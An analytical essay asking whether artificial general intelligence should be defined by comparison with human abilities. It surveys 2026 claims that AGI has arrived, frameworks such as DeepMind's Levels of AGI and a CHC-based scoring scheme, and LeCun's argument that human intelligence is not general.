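# Should artificial general intelligence be defined by reference to human capabilities?

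## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, machine intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Definitions of AGI differ on how wide the range of tasks has to be, how well the machine has to do them, and whom to compare it with. Most use humans as the standard, so a machine has AGI once it matches or exceeds what humans can do.

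### Claims that AGI has arrived

For most of the term's history these details made little practical difference, because no machine met any version of the definition. By September 2026 they mattered a good deal. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had already declared this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

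Brockman was more careful about claiming AGI than the coverage suggests. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him leaving readers to decide for themselves, then adding "I think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he expected that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". His claim is very hard to check because each listener supplies the threshold.

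In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, complained that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and noted that no generally accepted test exists. It also asked which system the claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an internal model stronger than Astra had generated the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. A company's models may together do things that no single one of them can.

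Two earlier claims did come with a standard. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the day qualified as AGI. Their standard was generality. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers trained it for, whereas a language model can take on a task from a description alone. They held that such models were competent at nearly any information task humans can do, provided the task can be posed and answered in words and the result quantified. They admitted that the models invented citations and got simple arithmetic wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable yet still a general-purpose computer.

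Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, started from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a phrase readers quote under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Erika Johnson, in a University of California account of the essay, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four placed current language models on the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it and we still call humans generally intelligent.

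A definition of AGI that refers to what "a human" can do has to specify whether it means one person or everyone. No individual can do almost all the cognitive tasks that at least one human can do, so the standard is much higher if it refers to everyone's abilities than if it refers to one person's. The definition also has to specify which tasks count. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as anthropocentric bias. One could reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, but then the restriction to cognitive tasks excludes some human abilities and needs its own defense.

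### Where the term came from

The comparison with people is as old as the phrase. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. The term spread only after about 2001, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title.

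Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a name for the effort to build thinking machines when most of the field considered it slightly mad. They never saw human-level ability as the goal. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. According to Musser, the term's meaning has since shifted, and people now use it to imply superhuman ability as well as generality. Agüera y Arcas, interviewed for the same article, wants the two kept separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

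### The four parts of a definition

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three undeclared choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. To compare definitions, it helps to separate four parts.

Task scope is the set of tasks over which a system must perform or learn. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects definitions used at the big companies. Microsoft's AI chief describes the common view as matching humans at "all tasks", Google refers to "most cognitive tasks", and OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Plumbing is in scope under Microsoft's and OpenAI's wording but not Google's. Such differences in wording can change forecasts considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and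 Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. These forecasts are now old, but they differ by 69 years even though jobs consist of tasks.

The reference group is the set of people the system is compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that the company definitions could mean the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one, or an average over humanity. For a skill that few people have, this choice can determine whether a system counts as human-level. The median adult cannot translate Portuguese into Japanese at all, so a machine that gets one sentence in five right is far above that standard, but it is far worse than people who know both languages.

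A definition of AGI must also specify whether to score performance on tasks or the ability to learn them. A system trained on a million solved examples may do a task perfectly and still be a poor learner. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI has some connection to continuous learning, which a model with fixed internal parameters lacks. Brockman replied that a model can write notes to itself and consult them later, and that whether memory is stored in the notes or the parameters is a detail. They disagreed about what counts as learning, which no benchmark of finished work could have settled. Aguilera Briones found the same split when he applied several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions that scored performance but failed under those that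 scored the acquisition of skills. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of definition does not depend on them.

Some philosophers raise an objection that applies to all definitions based on test results, whether or not they mention people. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin recalled an old counterexample, a gigantic look-up table that could in principle give the right typed answer to every typed question but that nobody would call intelligent. On his view, behavior is evidence of intelligence, and how much it proves depends on what one knows about the thing producing it.

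A definition also has to specify a threshold, meaning how well a system must perform and on what share of the tasks. Most definitions give neither number. A system that excels at nine tenths of the tasks and fails badly at the rest would pass if the definition requires success on "most" tasks, but not if it requires success on "all" of them. An average over all the tasks would hide the failures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage are unusually explicit. As AGI Society notes, they listed ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The choice of eight has no deep justification, and Chen and his coauthors concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we can recognize clear cases without one, much as we can tell that a person is tall. That is reasonable,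 but Astra is not a clear case.

### Three ways for people to enter

A definition of AGI can refer to humans in three ways, and arguments about AGI often confuse them. Suppose a restaurant is considering buying a dishwashing machine. If the owner lists everything the kitchen porter does in a shift and requires the machine to do it all, the porter is the source of the tasks. If the owner requires the machine to finish the manufacturer's standard load of plates faster than the porter would, the porter is the pass mark. If the owner reports that the machine does the work of three porters, the porter is the unit of measurement, and that figure alone doesn't establish whether the machine is good enough to buy.

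Each of these is independent of the others. The owner could take the list of chores from the porter's shift but set the pass mark by the hygiene code, in bacteria per plate. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without requiring them to work like horses or limiting them to a horse's strength.

AGI definitions mix these roles. In Gubrud's definition, humans supply both the pass mark (the brain to rival) and the tasks (work that would otherwise need a person). The evaluation group METR uses people as a unit of measurement when it rates a model by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks it can finish. Anyone who objects to defining AGI by reference to humans therefore has to specify which role they mean. Goertzel's remark that the human level is arbitrary counts against using people as a pass mark, but not as a source of tasks. Yann LeCun's complaint that human intelligence is not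 general applies mainly to the tasks.

### Effects, profits and legal categories

Some definitions measure AI by its effects on society instead of comparing it with people. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the term "transformative AI" from 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This suits a funder who cares about consequences, and it allows for the possibility that many narrow systems together change the world. However, nobody can test a model for it in advance. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. Transformative AI belongs to the last of these categories, so regulation, electricity prices and the caution of managers all affect whether a system qualifies. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic,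 uses the same term but defines it by comparison with people. As Fletcher and Khan describe his version, an agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without realizing that it is an AI, and transformative AI exists once agents can do this for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

The best-known financial criterion for AGI comes from a contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform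 humans at most commercially valuable work, a requirement that retellings often omit. From October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

These terms are no longer in force. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27, under which OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

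Profit was always an odd measure of intelligence, because a model that its makers give away earns nothing however capable it is, and a narrow system for placing advertisements can earn a fortune. Fletcher and Khan add that attaching money to a threshold may reward those who have to declare it for delaying and being vague. The contract did offer a figure that accountants could debate, but the phrase "able to generate" made even that imprecise.

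The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" without referring to humans, as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an indicative test is whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, images or video. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than with humans. A regulator can apply these tests before a model is used. But the Act doesn't specify how well a model must perform the tasks, and a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The general-purpose category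 wasn't meant to identify AGI, and it would be a mistake to use it that way because it includes many models that nobody would call AGI.

A definition can avoid the term AGI and still compare AI with people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds the term imprecise and burdened with science fiction, and in an October 2024 essay he proposed "powerful AI" instead. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has every interface available to a person working remotely, and runs at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. This description still uses humans to set the required level of ability and to measure speed. Amodei has changed the reference group from people in general to the most accomplished scientists, and has been more specific than most about the rest of the definition.

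### Does the disagreement show that the concept is empty?

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026 that AGI is not an incoherent idea, as some people conclude from the conflicting verdicts of its many definitions. He said that a destination which is clear from far away becomes vague as one arrives. "Paris" is a clear enough destination from a hundred miles away, but in the suburbs travelers can disagree about whether they have arrived, which is no reason to doubt that Paris exists. Similarly, nobody had to choose among definitions of AGI to judge Deep Blue, which failed all of them, whereas Astra passes some and fails others. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognize as AGI and that "it hasn't played out like that at all", which is roughly what one would expect if Irving is right.

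The reply succeeds against the argument that disagreement about what counts as AGI makes the concept incoherent. It is less clear that the competing definitions describe the same thing. Aguilera Briones thinks that the leading definitions measure different quantities, and that more evidence about what systems can do will not reconcile them. If Irving is right, the disagreement should fade as systems improve, because a strong enough machine will satisfy every reasonable definition. If the definitions measure different things, a machine could keep getting better at the work people do while remaining a slow learner, and the disagreement would continue even after systems were past the borderline cases.

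## Definitions that compare machines with people

The most influential attempt to turn the comparison with people into a precise definition is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI.

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in a paper first posted in 2023, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid in place of a single threshold. The grid rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given level of performance. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

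| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
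| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence. The team revised the paper in September 2025 and replaced Level 4's original name, "Virtuoso", but still listed no general system above Level 1.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with writing by adults who are literate and fluent in English. The writer Benjamin Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting because employers don't hire at random for most jobs.

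Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition because robotics lags behind other abilities and most existing definitions leave them out too. They think a body makes a system more general but isn't a requirement. They allow that a system may need one to learn certain things about the world, in which case a body would be a means of reaching AGI. They do require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use.

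These definitions judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person to qualify as AGI. It doesn't have to be deployed either. Otherwise, a legal obstacle to deployment could prevent a system from being AGI even if it had all the necessary abilities.

Rival definitions of AGI can be placed on a single scale with several levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at the Emerging level and OpenAI's nearer to Exceptional. Some people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what the systems can do and differ only on which level should be called AGI.

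### What the levels leave open

The paper doesn't propose a test. It leaves open which tasks a test should include, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. It says a Competent system must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", but elsewhere the team expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

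Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 30th on the rest. If a majority of tasks is enough, the system is Expert, because it clears the 90th percentile on 60% of them. If the rule requires 90% of tasks, the system is only Emerging, because it falls short of the 50th percentile, the threshold for Competent, on 40% of them. No required share would make it Competent, because any requirement up to 60% makes it Expert and anything stricter makes it Emerging.

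The choice of comparison group matters as much. Suppose one adult in ten can sight-read music, and a system does it better than 30% of those who can. Compared with all adults, the system outperforms the 90% who can't sight-read and 30% of the rest, which puts it at the 93rd percentile. In general, if a share *s* of adults has a skill, and a system outperforms everyone without it and a fraction *p* of those with it, the system outperforms 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults. If all the weak tasks in the earlier example were like this one, the same system would be Expert under either rule when compared with all adults.

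The choice of comparison group hardly matters for skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing faces. It doesn't matter at Level 5 either, because the best performer in the world belongs to both groups. In other cases, someone also has to decide how much ability a person needs to count as skilled. In mathematics, the requirement could be a school certificate or a career in research, and a system's percentile would be very different under each.

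### Adding up abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. It also lists the tasks and gives a way of scoring them. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many tests and using a statistical method, factor analysis, to find groups of tests on which scores tend to rise and fall together. They take each group as evidence of a broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

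| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

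The tasks are descriptions with examples, such as recalling the plot of a film shown the previous weekend, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. Because there is no fixed set of questions to train on, it is harder for a company to raise its score that way, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a model more than a year old, so it would be wrong to quote it as the current distance from AGI.

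A total can also hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would forget everything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power. If that comparison is right, a system's lowest score, which is zero for GPT-5, is a better summary than the total.

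Whether current systems deserve that zero depends on what counts as memory. Brockman's view that a model can write notes and consult them later is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. Their example is a model that keeps a whole project in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently. They think this is inefficient and breaks down over days or weeks of accumulated material. Testers could check that claim about performance by letting a system keep notes and then asking it about last month's work. If it answered as well as a colleague would, it's hard to see why a definition based on capabilities should depend on where it had kept the information.

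A deeper worry is that the ten abilities come from how test scores vary among people. Abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines, so a test that is a good indicator of a broad ability in a person may be a poor one in a model. Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers would need to check human psychological tests for this before using them on computers. A score of 100% also doesn't correspond to a typical graduate, because it requires mastery of everything on the list, which many well-educated adults presumably lack.

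### Profiles without a total

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the people who devised the Levels of AGI proposed measuring the human side of the comparison properly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the eight.

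Under their proposal, testers would give the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The team doesn't combine the ten percentages into a total or name a profile that would count as AGI, but it holds that a system lagging behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

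This avoids the 90% problem between faculties but not within them, because testers still have to merge many task scores into one figure for each faculty. The team suggests either simple aggregation or a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of answers. Perception covers both sight and hearing, so with simple averaging, excellent hearing could make up for poor sight.

Levels of AGI compared systems with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new scheme compares them with adults who have a secondary education. The new scheme also counts legal and medical knowledge as memory, and a system that knew less medicine than a weak doctor could still outscore nearly everyone in the sample.

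Most people are not above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. So requiring a system to be above the median on every faculty can be quite demanding, even though it sounds like "as good as an average person". Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and report no results for real ones. They say good tests are still lacking for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

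### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what systems accomplish and uses economic value as a yardstick. They object that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that measuring economic value seems to require deploying the system. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

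The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the more direct tests of part of this definition. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

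That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work that people had paid for. The result also bears on Brockman's claim about Astra. If Astra fails to match a professional on roughly four projects in five, it doesn't outperform humans at most remote freelance work, even if it does well at other tasks.

A score above 50% wouldn't show that a system met the charter's definition, though. The index covers only work that a client can specify and receive remotely, which leaves out nursing, construction and much of management. A system can pass by matching a professional, but the charter's definition requires it to "outperform" humans. The score also measures the share of projects completed, not the share of economic value, and one project may be worth far more than another. Completing a commission is weak evidence that a system would be "highly autonomous" over months in a job where nobody writes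 out the assignment.

### Which people, and with what tools?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" can't define anything, because human abilities vary by individual, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources. He concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison. He also makes a separate argument, closer to LeCun's, that humans aren't general in any formal sense.

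Majumdar is right to object to the bare phrase, as the music example shows. But it can be fixed by naming the people and the conditions, as Burnell and colleagues do. Majumdar's own framework permits this. He holds that a claim about AGI has meaning only relative to a stated family of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a resource budget. "Better than half of a specified sample of adults, given an hour and a calculator" can serve as the measure of performance and part of the budget.

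It is harder to decide which tools the people in the comparison should have. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave the matter open, but suggest that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver who has modern safety aids. For office work, the same approach would mean comparing an AI system with professionals who use AI. The human standard would then rise with each new model, so a system could improve greatly without getting closer to it.

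### Above the best human

Because a percentile can't exceed 100, a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that could win even after giving the champion a large handicap both belong at Level 5. Morris and colleagues count abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals, as superhuman, but they have no way to rank systems by those abilities.

This is a serious defect in a scale for comparing superhuman systems, but it matters little for deciding whether a system has reached AGI, because nearly every proposed threshold is at or below the level of the best human.

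A definition can also set the bar above human ability while still measuring against people. AI Futures, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd quotes, calls a system superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 60 on a test and the best human scores 80, the system must score 120. This comparison only works if a 20-point gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale and the test allows scores above 100.

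A test can instead use a machine as its reference point. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) scales its questions to a reference language model so that it can rank systems above that model. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, it could certify 51 of the 107 valid questions. The range above the reference was limited and thinly covered, although it may still have room for much stronger models. Dropping the human comparison therefore doesn't by itself remove the limit on how capable a system the test can rank.

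### Hard tasks before easy ones

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test on which leading models sometimes fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. If the tasks machines find hard are so different from the ones people find hard, there may be no single moment when machines reach "human level". A system may far surpass every human at the tasks people find hard years before it can do all the tasks people find easy.

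The exam has 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't describe easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, follows the principle that testers should determine what people find easy without considering how models perform. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on it.

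The contrast with mathematics also comes partly from how success is scored. A proof needs to succeed only once, and a computer can check it, so failed attempts don't count. The five best models also have no trouble with the exam if only one attempt has to succeed. They are not reliable, though, and most definitions of AGI don't say how much reliability they require. People make mistakes too. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so a fair comparison would hold people to the same rule.

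The human comparison is still useful, even though unevenness makes a single score or date misleading. We call counting mugs easy because people find it easy, and without that comparison a system's failure to count them wouldn't seem odd. Todd also defends the human level as a natural place to draw the line, on the practical grounds that a system with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything we can could act independently and add to the workforce.

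I find that a persuasive reason to care about the line, but the largest effects could come before a system crosses it. Todd reports the policy researcher Helen Toner's view that AI will stay very uneven in its abilities long into the period when it transforms society. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to carry out all of AI research without human help, could arrive before AGI as they define it.

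## LeCun's case that human intelligence is not general

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He argues that AGI is the wrong name for human-level AI, because humans are specialized, and that human performance is the wrong target for AI research. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept the first and reject the second by dropping the word "general" and still trying to match people. LeCun himself came close to this position for several years.

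### From "human-level AI" to SAI

In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*), LeCun said he disliked the term "AGI" because it implies that human intelligence is general, but he was content with "human level intelligence". In a May 2022 Facebook post, quoted in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022), he wrote that there is no such thing as AGI but that "Human Level AI" may be "a useful goal". He still preferred that term in April 2024, according to The Next Web's (2024) coverage of a Meta event in London.

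Currin (2024) reports in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that by October 2024 LeCun was recommending the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which Meta had adopted. In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer". In February 2026, he used another term, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), in a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv.

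"Human-level AI" makes the comparison with people explicit, so it answers only the complaint about the name. "Advanced machine intelligence" drops the comparison but doesn't specify how capable a system has to be. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun applies this second term to the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, not necessarily at the human level. He also says that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". The Alignment Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that what he predicts would meet most people's definition of AGI. His claim that human intelligence is not general can therefore be right without changing anyone's forecast.

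### Evolution, chess and blind spots

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues make both claims most fully in the SAI paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They start from evolution, which honed the skills people need to survive in the physical world. That is why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess was much easier to automate.

People call human intelligence general in two senses, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject both. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans can specialize in anything, from medicine to plumbing. In response, they cite Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player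 ever. He is far weaker than programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people can't adapt well to tasks far from those they evolved for.

The chess example shows that people are worse than machines at chess. Levels of AGI separates performance from generality, and the example is about performance. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience reply that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. Chess may even be evidence that human intelligence is general, because people learn chess, algebra and flying aircraft even though evolution didn't select for any of them.

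LeCun also argues that people overestimate the range of their own intelligence because they can't conceive of the problems outside it. He said in December 2025 that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," but that there are many problems we can't imagine.

LeCun had given a more exact version of this argument on Fridman's podcast. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. He thinks that if someone rerouted them in a fixed but random order, even in infancy, the visual cortex would never learn to see as well, because its neurons connect mostly to their neighbors and depend on signals from nearby points in a scene arriving close together. He then counts the patterns that a visual system might have to recognize, treating each fiber as either active or inactive. Recognizing a pattern means labeling every possible input "present" or "absent". Two fibers give four possible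 inputs and 16 ways of labeling them. A million fibers give 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the cortex can compute only a minute fraction of them.

The count is right, but it applies to every physical machine. A system with *N* bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states, so it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits to be capable of all those sortings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. LeCun accepts this, and told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence. But if "general" means able to handle every possible function, then nothing is general, and we can't use the word to distinguish a person from a thermostat. We normally use it less strictly, as when we call a shop a general store even though it doesn't sell everything.

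The rewiring example is better because it identifies a specific assumption built into the brain. But it concerns only the visual cortex, not everything a person can do. Someone with a computer could probably unscramble the signals, since neighboring points in a scene tend to change together. Similarly, people echolocate far worse than bats but have built sonar. There may still be useful problems whose structure nobody could detect even with instruments. LeCun suggests that the molecules of a gas might move in patterns we aren't wired to perceive. That is possible, but nobody can estimate how many such problems there are, so the argument doesn't show how specialized people are.

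### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable. It is feasible if a system could in theory meet it. It is consistent if, when it claims generality, it describes something that is general. It is assessable if it gives a clear measure of progress. They find a fault in every rival definition they list, and name only one fault for each even where they see several.

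| Definition | Fault | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Demis Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task humans can | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| François Chollet: acquire skills efficiently | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
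| OpenAI's charter, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only economically valuable tasks |
| OpenAI's charter, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks |
| Morris and colleagues: wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources |
| Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources |

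Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition twice, for different faults. The two criticisms are compatible, but the first wrongly attributes the definition to Morris and colleagues, who were only discussing it. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that Morris and colleagues' own definition focuses on performance over adaptation. This objection is weak, because that definition requires a general system to be able to learn new skills. Finite resources also don't obviously prevent a machine from reaching the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

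A definition that uses the word "general" cannot pass both of the first two tests, because it isn't feasible if it covers everything computable and isn't consistent if it covers anything less. The verdicts therefore depend on reading "general" as "universal", which few of the people on the list intended. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics. They answer that a field's name for its goal affects what people try to build, and that the belief that humans are general has led some to define AGI as imitating humans, which is too limited a goal. Their answer gives a reason to care about the second claim, but it doesn't show that the rival definitions contradict themselves.

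### What No Free Lunch shows

Both LeCun and the SAI paper appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorems, a family of results from the 1990s about learning and optimization. To illustrate, suppose there are three lamps, each on or off, and a learner sees the first two and has to predict the third. There are eight possible combinations. Any rule the learner uses, such as "same as the second lamp", is right for exactly four of them, because whatever the first two lamps show, the third is on in one combination and off in another. If all eight combinations are equally likely, no way of learning beats guessing.

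Now suppose that half the time a single switch controls all three lamps, and otherwise each lamp is on or off at random. "Same as the second lamp" is then right 75% of the time and "opposite" 25%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that every row is equally likely, and here the rows are not.

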